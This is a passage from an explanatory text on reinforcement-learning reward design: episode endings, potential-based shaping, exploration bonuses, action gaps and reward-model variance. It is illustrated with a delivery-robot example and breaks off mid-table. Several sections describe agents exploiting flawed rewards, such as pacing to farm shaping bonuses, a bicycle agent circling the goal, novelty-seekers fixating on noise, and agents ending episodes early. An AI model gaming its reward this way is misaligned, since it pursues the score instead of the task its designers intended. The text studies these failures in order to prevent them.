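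Rewards that can be positive or negative did best in the grid tasks because they penalise wrong actions. If wrong actions earn −R in the simplified case above, looping returns less than finishing for any γ. But these results come from three training runs per method, all on tasks where the agent should end the episode by reaching a goal. Kostrikov and colleagues point out a weakness of the same formula in tasks where the agent should keep the episode going. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

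Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning the reward for the absorbing state too. They add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode is over, and they train the discriminator on the expert's endings as well as the agent's. The reward after the end can then be positive or negative, depending on whether the expert tends to end up there. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, an agent trained this way learned quickly from human demonstrations, while an agent with positive rewards and the usual zero after the end failed completely.

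This solution works less well for tasks that can end in several ways. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so stepping into lava and reaching the goal earn the same reward from then on. Jena and colleagues' version of the method succeeded 100% of the time in the Empty task but only 26% in the GoToDoor task, where opening a door at random would succeed 25% of the time.

Two programs that implement the same algorithm can even have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests to detect this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the agent should stay in the first test and leave in the second. Two implementations of the standard adversarial method matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second. A third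 did the reverse, so either test alone would have missed the bias in some of these programs.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

When developers fit a reward function to people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, the choices usually can't determine the constant added to every reward. If both clips have n steps, adding c to every reward adds cn to both totals. The usual statistical model uses only the difference between the totals, so even unlimited comparisons wouldn't determine c. Freire and colleagues saw the effect in their paired tests, where an agent trained on comparisons matched the expert in some runs and was no better than random in others, depending on the random numbers its reward function started with.

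In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest including steps after the episode's end in the clips and fixing their reward at zero. If the episode ends after the first step of a three-step clip, adding a constant c to every reward before the end adds c to that clip's total, but 3c to the total of a three-step clip in which the episode continues. The difference between the totals changes, so people's choices between the clips provide evidence about the constant.

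This doesn't fully solve the problem, because small errors add up when an agent can follow a loop, meaning a route that starts and ends in the same state. If the learned rewards around some loop add up to more than zero, the best policy in an undiscounted task is to go round forever. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy is to end the episode. Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that maximised the total of the learned numbers with agents that took the action with the highest number in each state. One kind of agent did better than the other in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which. They warn that a bias towards or against ending often remains even when the clips include steps after the end.

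Developers who train a chatbot by scoring each answer separately avoid this problem. If they instead added up the learned scores over a whole conversation, adding 1 to each score would favour longer conversations and subtracting 1 would favour shorter ones.

### Choosing and checking the value of ending

A designer should begin by listing every way an episode can end and deciding what each is worth. For the robot, a safe delivery in ten steps is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so setting parking at 0 implies that a delivery is worth having only if it takes fewer than ten steps. If the owner would wait up to 40 steps before preferring no delivery, parking should be set at 10 − 40 = −30. With B = 360 and only the short route available, delivery is worth −28, so the robot should park if parking is worth 0 but deliver if parking is worth −30.

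Each kind of ending then needs its own absorbing state, so that success and failure can have different values. If an ending is worth v, the designer can give a reward of v once, when the agent enters that state, or (1 − γ)v at every step there, which has the same discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a value of −30 becomes −0.3 per step. In potential-based shaping, the usual convention is to set Φ to 0 in terminal states, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

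*Handling Time Limits*, a guide for the Gymnasium library of training environments, explains that the last state before a practical time limit is not terminal, because the task would have continued. If a walking robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, it still has about 100 in discounted reward to come when the programmer stops the simulation, so the learning algorithm should use that estimate instead of zero as the last state's value. If the limit is part of the task, the state should include the time remaining.

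Designers can also make every episode the same length. The documentation of imitation, a library for learning from human data, warns against variable-length episodes under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". But early endings tend to speed up training, because the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter. With a fixed length, a robot that falls over in the first second lies there until the episode ends.

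The designer can test the reward function by adding a constant to every reward, including those in the absorbing states. The best policy should stay the same. If it changes, the code probably still gives some ending a value of zero. The test is safest on a small version of the task that can be solved exactly, because large constants can slow down learning.

The designer can then add the constant k only to steps before the end to see how much the policy depends on the penalty for delay and the value of ending. The robot's best option changes at k = −3 and k = 1/3. Since 1/3 is close to zero, the designer should ask the owner again how much a step of delay matters compared with the vase.

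To test a learned reward function, the designer can train two more agents, one that receives a reward of +1 at every step and one that receives −1. If either does nearly as well as the agent trained on the learned rewards, the task is too easy to solve by just prolonging or ending the episode, and the designer needs a different test.

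## Adding guidance rewards without changing the goal

The delivery robot earns its 10 points only when it reaches the end of a route. Early in training it moves almost at random, so in a large house it might wander for a very long time before delivering its first parcel. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The name goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s taught animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler steps. The agent trains on the original and added rewards together, but the designer still judges it by the original reward alone.

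### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step that brings the robot closer to its destination and nothing for a step away from it. Combined with the existing −1 per step, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. One step forward and one step back therefore earn 1 point in total and leave the robot where it started. Without discounting, the robot can earn unlimited reward by pacing, so it never delivers the parcel. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't solve this, because pacing forever is worth (2 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²), or about 51, while going straight to the destination is worth less than 20 by either route.

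Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

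The robot's designer can fix the bonus by subtracting 3 points for every step away from the destination. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −4, so a cycle earns −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

### Why a refundable bonus is harmless

The general version of this fix gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like a height. The agent gains points when it climbs and gives them back when it descends. For a step from s to s′, the guidance is

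F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is −3 times the number of steps left. Ng and colleagues proved that adding guidance of this form does not change which policies are optimal, for any function Φ of the state.

To see why, add up the guidance along three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of s₁ appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both times with the weight γ. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way. After n steps, the return with guidance is

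G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. In a task that ends, the designer removes this term by setting Φ to 0 in every terminal state. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

The same sum works from any state and any first action, so every action value becomes

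Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

This holds for the optimal policy and for any other fixed policy. The gaps in value between actions in the same state don't change, and a policy that falls 1 point short of the best one still falls 1 point short.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. If a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a discounted task, we can split it into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

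The part in brackets doesn't change which policy is best. The rest rewards the agent for every step that ends in a state with a high potential. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets an extra 10 points per step for as long as it stays in a state with a potential of 1,000.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a loop can earn guidance rewards, although people sometimes explain the theorem by saying that it earns none. Suppose Φ is −100 everywhere except at the ends, where it is 0, and γ = 0.99. Every ordinary step, including one in a circle, then earns an extra −99 + 100 = 1 point. A step that ends the episode earns an extra 0 + 100 = 100 points, which equals the discounted value of one extra point per step forever. Circling therefore earns no more guidance than stopping does. This is also a way to add a constant to every step without favouring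 longer episodes.

### The potential at the end of an episode

For the robot, let γ = 1 and let Φ be the negative of the number of steps left, so Φ is −2 at the junction and 0 at every end. The first step of the long route takes the robot to a place four steps from the destination, where Φ is −4.

| Option | Return without guidance | Guidance | Return with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 8 |
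| Long route | 5 | −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 7 |
| Park | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The guidance has to give the robot 2 points for parking, even though parking means giving up on the delivery. Suppose a house has only the short route, with a 45% chance of breaking the vase. Without the guidance, delivery is worth 8 − 0.45 × 20 = −1 and parking is worth 0, so the robot should park. With the guidance, delivery is worth 1 and parking is worth 2, so the robot still parks. If the designer left out the 2 points for parking, parking would be worth 0 and the robot would deliver.

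Suppose the designer gives the parked state a potential of 10, perhaps because the robot can charge its battery there. Parking then earns 10 − (−2) = 12, more than the 8 for the short route, so the robot never leaves the junction.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of this kind with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With guidance rewards added, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Ng and colleagues had not considered what potential the goal states should have. This matters mainly when there are several possible endings, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then depends on which one the agent reaches.

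Grześ had earlier suggested giving no guidance reward on the last step. This doesn't work, because the sum then ends one step earlier and leaves the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between routes. The potential has to be zero wherever a run stops, including at a step limit. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Time limits that aren't part of the task are an exception. If the learning algorithm uses an estimate of the future return at the cut-off, the last state should keep its potential, Φ. An estimate learned with guidance rewards is already lower by Φ, and keeping the potential offsets this.

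### What the converse requires

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that guidance based on differences in potential is the only kind a designer can safely add without knowing the transition probabilities or the original rewards. Any other kind can make a suboptimal policy look best, though it may be harmless in a particular environment.

For example, suppose the designer adds 0.3 points for the first step of the short route and nothing else. No potential produces this bonus. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the ends, the junction would need a potential of −0.3, and then parking would have to earn 0.3 too. The bonus does no harm in the original house, because the short route was already the best and only rises from 6 to 6.3. In a house where the short route has a 16% chance of breaking the vase, it is worth 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, so the robot should take the long route, which is worth 5.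 The bonus raises the short route to 5.1, so the robot takes it instead.

*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of online notes, calls this a partial converse because it depends on assumptions about the transitions, and adds that Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions. The notes also trace the main theorem to 1975, when Evan Porteus published a similar result under the name "transformation method". Porteus also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the best policy.

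### Guidance as a head start

If guidance of this kind never changes the best policy, it can help only by changing how the agent gets there. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), worked out what it does to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, Q-learning moves one entry of the table by a fraction of its error, which is the difference between the entry and what the step suggests it should be. With a reward of r and guidance, the error is

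r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Now take a second agent that gets no guidance but starts with every estimate higher by Φ(s). Its error is

r + γ × [max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number, so if the two agents have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on the differences between the actions' estimates, as the most common rules do, will choose the same actions for both agents. For a small problem, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the starting estimates to Φ and leaving the rewards unchanged.

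Guidance from a poorly chosen potential can therefore slow learning, even though the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. If the starting estimates are below the true values, an agent may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal. If they are too high, the agent tries everything that still looks promising, and in a deterministic environment the time to reach the goal grows only polynomially.

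The equivalence is exact when the estimates are stored in a table. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so correcting one estimate shifts others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that the equivalence also holds for neural networks.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. For the robot, this value is 6 at the junction, so the returns of 6, 5 and 0 become 0, −1 and −6. The average immediate reward is then 0 for every best action and negative for every other action. Even a robot that considered only the next reward would take the short route, whereas without the potential it would park every time.

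A designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate is often available. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each step earns −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated each square's value as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If t is the estimated number of steps for the whole trip and the agent has completed n of the five stages, they set the potential to −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t once the agent has all four flags.

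### Potentials that change, and bonuses for exploring

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, for instance by using the agent's own latest estimates. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe under a condition on timing. The guidance for a step has to be

γΦ(s′) at the time of arrival − Φ(s) at the time of arrival in s

so that each visit to a state uses one version of its potential for both arriving and leaving. Suppose the hall's potential drops from 5 to 3 while the robot is there. If the program adds 5 when the robot arrives and subtracts 3 when it leaves, the robot gains 2 points from the visit, and the sum no longer cancels.

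This mistake is easy to make because many algorithms store past steps and train on them again. If the program recomputes only one half of the guidance with a newer potential, the theorem no longer applies. Recomputing both halves with the current potential restores a valid form, but the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem each time the potential changes. According to the same review, there is little theory on how this affects a neural network's training.

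Bonuses for exploring are harder to fit into this form. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that agents typically get an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses can change the best policy. An agent rewarded for novelty may stay in front of a television showing random noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learn to take risks around the skulls that can kill them, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

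Researchers have tried several ways of making such bonuses safe. One group published a method in 2015 for converting any bonus into a potential-based one, but another group showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. A second approach reduces the bonus to zero before training ends. A third subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of the episode. With discounting, the amount subtracted must grow with the delay. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after a thousand steps requires subtracting about 23,000 points, which may be one reason the method works poorly in long games.

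In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the last two approaches and a generalisation of the third on Montezuma's Revenge. None did better than the ordinary, unsafe bonus. They then dropped the requirement that guidance change the value of every action equally, since it is enough that the best actions stay tied for best and all others stay worse. For example, a bonus of 0.9 for taking the long route raises its value from 5 to 5.9, which leaves the short route best at 6, although no potential could produce this bonus.

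Their method estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. It did better than both the ordinary bonus and the earlier safe methods. But the proof assumes exact values, while training uses a neural network's estimates. If the network wrongly values the long route at 4, the method allows a bonus of 1.9 and the robot takes the wrong route.

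### Which changes preserve which policies

The set of changes a designer can make depends on how much has to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact answers for a fixed, finite environment:

| What has to stay the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Every action value | Moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
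| How often an agent that sometimes errs picks each action | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| The ranking of all policies | The same, and positive rescaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state |

Each row allows every change in the row above it and more. Changes outside a row are not guaranteed to preserve what that row lists. The second row is about an agent that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β is a fixed number, so it picks higher-valued actions more often. Doubling every reward makes this agent choose the best action more reliably, so rescaling first appears in the third row.

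The third row holds because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the average rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. If two sets of average rewards rank all policies in the same order, their sums can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Only potential-based shaping can add the same constant to every policy's return, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results does not change the averages.

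These rules leave a great deal of freedom. On the robot's short route, the first step leads into the hall and the second leads past the vase to the destination. Here are three reward functions for the house, with γ = 1 and rewards averaged over the risk of breaking the vase:

| | Original | Same ranking of all policies | Same best policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the hall | −1 | 999 | −350 |
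| Step past the vase | 7 | −993 | 300 |
| First step of the long route | −1 | −1 | −60 |
| Rest of the long route | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Parking | 0 | 0 | −51 |
| **Short route, total** | 6 | 6 | −50 |
| **Long route, total** | 5 | 5 | −60 |
| **Park, total** | 0 | 0 | −51 |

The second reward function gives the hall a potential of 1,000 and everything else a potential of 0. The robot gets 999 points for entering the hall but loses the 1,000 points as soon as it leaves, in whichever direction, so every policy has the same return as before. Someone who looked only at the 999 points would wrongly conclude that the owner wanted the robot there above all else.

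The third function satisfies Skalse and colleagues' condition for keeping the same best policies, with Ψ (the new optimal value of each state) equal to −50 at the junction, 300 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. All three options now have negative returns, and parking is better than the long route. The short route is still the best, so an agent that reaches the optimal policy will behave as it would under the original rewards. But if training stops early, the agent may settle on parking, whereas the original function would have favoured the long route.

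The third function can also have the same weakness as the penalty for walking past the vase. If its 300 points don't depend on what happens to the vase, it still favours the short route in a house where that route has a 50% chance of breaking the vase. The second function keeps the 20-point penalty for breakage, so it favours the long route there, as the original does.

### A bounded bonus for a search agent

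Designers sometimes use guidance rewards that could change the best policy, but limit their size. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* with a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One question requires the model to identify the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, then his father, then the father's dynasty, which is the answer.

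The main reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures how well its words match the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If two attempts both end in a wrong answer, they both score 0, even if one found most of the evidence and the other found none. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 0.25 times the model's search progress, also measured from 0 to 1. They tried three measures of progress:

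- the share of the necessary facts that the model has found;
- the same share, but counting a fact only once the model has found the facts it depends on;
- whether any retrieved text contains the answer.

If the model finds the king and the dynasty but not the father, its progress is two thirds by the first measure and one third by the second.

The bonus counts only progress beyond the previous best, so the model can't collect points by repeating searches. But the bonus isn't potential-based, because the model keeps it at the end. The training algorithm samples five attempts at each question and compares their total rewards. If the full bonus were subtracted at the end, the guidance in every attempt would add up to zero and have no effect on training.

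Since the bonus is at most 0.25, a perfect answer always beats one that scores 0. More generally, the bonus can reverse the order of two attempts only if their F1 scores differ by less than 0.25. To see how often this would happen, Huang and colleagues applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts. These included 2,617 pairs of attempts at the same question with different F1 scores. The table shows the share of pairs whose order the bonus reversed:

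| Weight of the bonus | Facts in order of dependence | Retrieved text contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| 0.10 | 0.38% | 0.76% |
| 0.25 | 0.57% | 1.49% |
| 0.50 | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| 1.00 | 1.99% | 3.90% |

At a weight of 0.25, this comes to about 15 and 39 pairs. A reversal can also affect whether an attempt scores above or below its group's average, which determines whether training encourages or discourages it. At the same weight, the bonus changed this for 1.02% and 2.49% of the attempts whose scores differed from their group's average before the bonus was added.

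These rates come from attempts made before the researchers trained any model with the bonus. Training with the bonus might teach a model to gather evidence at the expense of its answers, which would make reversals more common. The results show no sign of serious harm. Across seven sets of questions, the average F1 was 51.25% after training on F1 alone and between 52.64% and 52.82% with the bonus, depending on the measure of progress.

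Leaving the total reward unchanged and crediting the particular search that found new evidence gave a larger improvement. With the first measure of progress, this raised the average F1 to 54.34%. Shuffling the credit among searches from different attempts at the same question lowered it to 52.22%. Much of the benefit therefore came from crediting the right search.

The weight of 0.25 also doesn't limit the bonus in every case. When all five attempts have the same F1 score, only the bonus distinguishes them. A smaller weight then has almost the same effect on training, because the algorithm divides the differences in reward by their spread, and the smaller weight shrinks both. Of the 768 groups of saved attempts, 332 had tied F1 scores. At every weight the researchers tried, the bonus produced a training signal in 63 of those tied groups with the dependence measure and in 49 with the answer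 measure.

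## When rewards differ only slightly

In the tied groups of search attempts, rewards differed only by a small bonus. Whether a small difference in reward matters depends on whether the agent already knows each option's value or must still learn it.

If an agent knows the values exactly, even a tiny difference between them is enough to determine its best choice. With B = 29, the delivery robot's short route is worth 8 − 2.9 = 5.1 and the long route is worth 5, so the best policy takes the short route every time. At B = 30, both routes are worth 5 and both are optimal. An agent that chooses partly at random does respond to the size of the gap, and a number called the temperature sets how much.

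If the reward function leaves out an outcome, that outcome never contributes to a gap in reward between policies. The robot's rewards, for example, leave out the cat. If a route over the cat is one step shorter than a route around it, it is worth 1 more and the best policy takes it. The best policy would take it even if the gain were only 0.001. With a penalty of just 5 for hitting the cat, the robot would walk up to five extra steps to avoid it. Designers therefore need to check for missing outcomes as well as wrong numbers.

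### How many trials a gap requires

A robot that learns from experience has to estimate the value of each route from individual trips. The long route always returns 5, so one trip is enough. The short route returns either 8 or 8 − B, and its standard deviation, a measure of how far returns typically fall from their average, is B × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3B. After n trips, the typical error in the robot's average (the standard error) is 0.3B/√n. Suppose we want the gap to be at least two standard errors, so that the robot prefers the wrong route only 2% or 3% of the time. It then needs

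n = (2 × standard deviation / gap)²

| | B = 20 | B = 29 | B = 29, all rewards × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the routes | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 6 | 8.7 | 870 |
| Trips needed | 144 | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |

After 144 trips with B = 29, the robot would still prefer the long route about 47% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 wouldn't help, whether B is 29 or 20, because it would make the noise 100 times as large too.

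With B = 20, the routes tie when the chance of breaking the vase is 3/20 = 15%, so the robot has to tell a 10% risk from a 15% risk. With B = 29, they tie at 3/29, or about 10.3%. Telling 10% from 10.3% takes far more trips. Neither threshold depends on the overall scale of the rewards.

The same square appears when there are many options. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) gives a lower bound on the number of trials needed to find the best option with a probability of error of at most δ:

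c × log(1/δ) × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + …)

Here each Δ is the gap between the best option and one of the others, and c is a constant. Halving every gap therefore quadruples the bound. The formula takes the amount of noise as given, but some options are less noisy than others, and *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification* (2021) uses these differences to reduce the number of trials.

A designer can sometimes remove the noise from the rewards. If the designer replaces the penalty for breaking the vase with the 2-point penalty for walking past it, every trip by the short route returns 6, and one trip by each route is enough to show which is better. But that penalty works only if the designer already knows the risk of breaking the vase.

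### Errors in the estimates

Estimates can also be wrong for reasons other than chance, for example because a neural network shares its parameters between states. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) works out when such errors affect the choice between two actions.

Suppose each estimate is within ε of the true value. In the worst case, the estimate for the better action is ε too low and the estimate for the other is ε too high, which brings them 2ε closer together. The errors can therefore reverse the choice only if the gap between the true values is less than 2ε, though a gap of exactly 2ε can produce a tie. With B = 20, errors of less than 0.5 can't change the robot's choice of route, but with B = 29, errors of 0.06 can.

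The same calculation shows that the harm is limited, because a wrong choice loses only the gap, which is then less than 2ε. Farahmand's slides put this as "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" However, small losses can add up over many steps.

Small gaps may also be rare. Suppose the share of situations with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, where a larger ζ (zeta) means fewer very small gaps. Wrong choices then cost at most 2ε each and occur in at most a share c × (2ε)^ζ of situations, so the average loss per choice is at most

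c × (2ε)^(1+ζ)

With ζ = 1, halving the errors cuts this limit to a quarter. In an example with 500 states, Farahmand found that each halving of the error cut the actual loss to about 28% of its previous size. This helps explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off.

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves related bounds for agents that learn the value of each state and use a predictive model to choose actions. A one-step example shows that the exponent in the bound can't be improved. Another example shows that if the errors in an agent's scores persist, its loss may never fall to zero.

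### Differences that come late

Discounting shrinks a difference in reward when the difference comes long after the choice that causes it. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. If the robot's choice at the junction leads it to break a vase 500 steps later, the 20-point penalty lowers the return at the junction by only about 0.13.

This changes the best policy as well as how hard it is to learn. A step saved now is worth 1, so even a perfect maximiser would accept the broken vase to save one step. If the maximiser instead chooses just before reaching the vase, the penalty counts almost in full.

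A learner then needs very accurate estimates in some places and only rough ones in others. An error of 0.1 could hide the penalty at the junction but would make no difference beside the vase.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether small gaps explain why learning often fails when γ is low. Their task was a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends, in which always going left was best for any discount factor. When the agent shared its estimates between neighbouring states, its final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below some threshold. When it kept a separate estimate for each state, it did well at every γ.

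The researchers then multiplied all the rewards, and therefore every gap, by 100. This had no significant effect. Neither did adding 100 to all the action values, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values. They concluded that the main problem was how much the gaps varied from state to state.

To fix this, they learn the logarithm of the value. In a corridor with a single reward of 1 at the end, the value of a state is a power of γ, and a step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps. This multiplies the value by γ², so it lowers the logarithm by the same amount, 2 × log(1/γ), everywhere in the corridor.

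Taking logarithms keeps values in the same order, so the best policy stays the same as long as the agent averages over random outcomes first. Averaging the logarithms instead would undervalue risky options. With this method, agents performed much better at low discount factors than before.

### Widening the gap

Gaps between the values of actions tend to be small when each action lasts only a moment. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the video game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. With a gap of that size, errors of just over 0.02 in each estimate, less than 0.2% of the average state value, could make the second-best action look best.

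One cause is that an action value is defined for an agent that acts optimally after the first action. The value of a bad action therefore reflects only the reward lost by making the mistake once, even if an agent that prefers the action would repeat it.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of trapping the agent in a bad state. They choose the numbers so that abstaining is worth 0 and eating once, then abstaining, is worth −ε. An agent that eats whenever it can has an expected return of −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly −2ε when γ is close to 1. If the value of eating reflected this repetition, the gap between eating and abstaining would be nearly twice as large.

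They first proposed an update rule that assumes the agent will repeat an action if the action leaves it in the same state. They then studied a more general method, advantage learning, which Leemon Baird had introduced in the 1990s. In their version, each update subtracts

α × [max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

from the usual target for Q(s, a), where α is at least 0 and less than 1. The subtraction is zero for the action that currently looks best and positive for the others. When the values settle, the best action keeps its true value and every gap is 1/(1 − α) times as large. With α = 0.9, the robot's values of 6, 5 and 0 become 6, −4 and −54.

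Bellemare and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policy if the agent can represent the values exactly. The best action can look worse than others only temporarily.

The larger gap protects the choice against errors that a network makes when it stores or interpolates values. The robot still needs 144 trips, though, because advantage learning multiplies the sampling error by the same factor as the gap. For example, if bad luck has lowered the robot's average return on the short route to 4.5, advantage learning will widen the gap in favour of the long route.

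Across 60 Atari games, agents trained with advantage learning did significantly better than the standard agent in 37 and worse in one. With longer training in a different setup, the median improvement was 8.4%. On a simulated bicycle, where a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, the first method produced successful rides sooner. The usual update at first produced policies that circled the goal forever.

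Researchers disagree about whether larger action gaps are always better. According to *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schaul and colleagues implicitly question the case for widening them. They found that the action the agent rates highest changes often during training, and that these changes help the agent explore.

In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) instead gave the network a final layer that adds a multiple of the outputs' average to each output. With a multiple of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become values of 7 and 5, so the network can use small numbers to represent large values that are close together.

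This increased the gap relative to the average value in a large majority of 57 Atari games. The new agent matched the standard agent's best overall performance in under 40% of the training time. But it also overestimated values less in every game, and Nagarajan and colleagues can't yet explain either effect. The larger gaps may therefore not be the reason it learned faster.

### Reward variance and training time

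Small differences in reward also slow the training of language models, for another reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function, called the reward model, to people's preferences between answers. They then usually train the language model with a policy gradient method. The language model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the answers earn nearly the same reward, training hardly changes the language model.

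Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance. For a given prompt, it is

average of [r(y) − r̄]²

where y is an answer drawn from the language model, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently. All rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an answer that the model almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

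Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, and let T be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount. Razin and colleagues prove that

T ≥ C / V^(1/3)

C depends on the size of the increase, the maximum length of an answer, the weight of the KL penalty and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. Dividing V by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the ground truth reward, which expresses what people want.

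The proof shows that when V is small, so is the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. The gradient also can't grow quickly, because its rate of change is small. The analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

### Why an accurate reward model can be slow

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a language model writes a good answer half the time and a bad answer otherwise. One reward model gives the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.50, and another gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Both are perfectly accurate, but the reward variance is 0.000025 under the first and 0.09 under the second. The minimum training time is therefore about 15 times as long with the first.

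Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme result for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for each answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can lead to fast improvement. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is bad.

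If a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the rewards matters.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the ground truth reward in place of human judges. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the ground truth rewards closer together without changing their order, and put all the rewards on the same scale. The table shows some of them:

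| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers |
|---|---|---|
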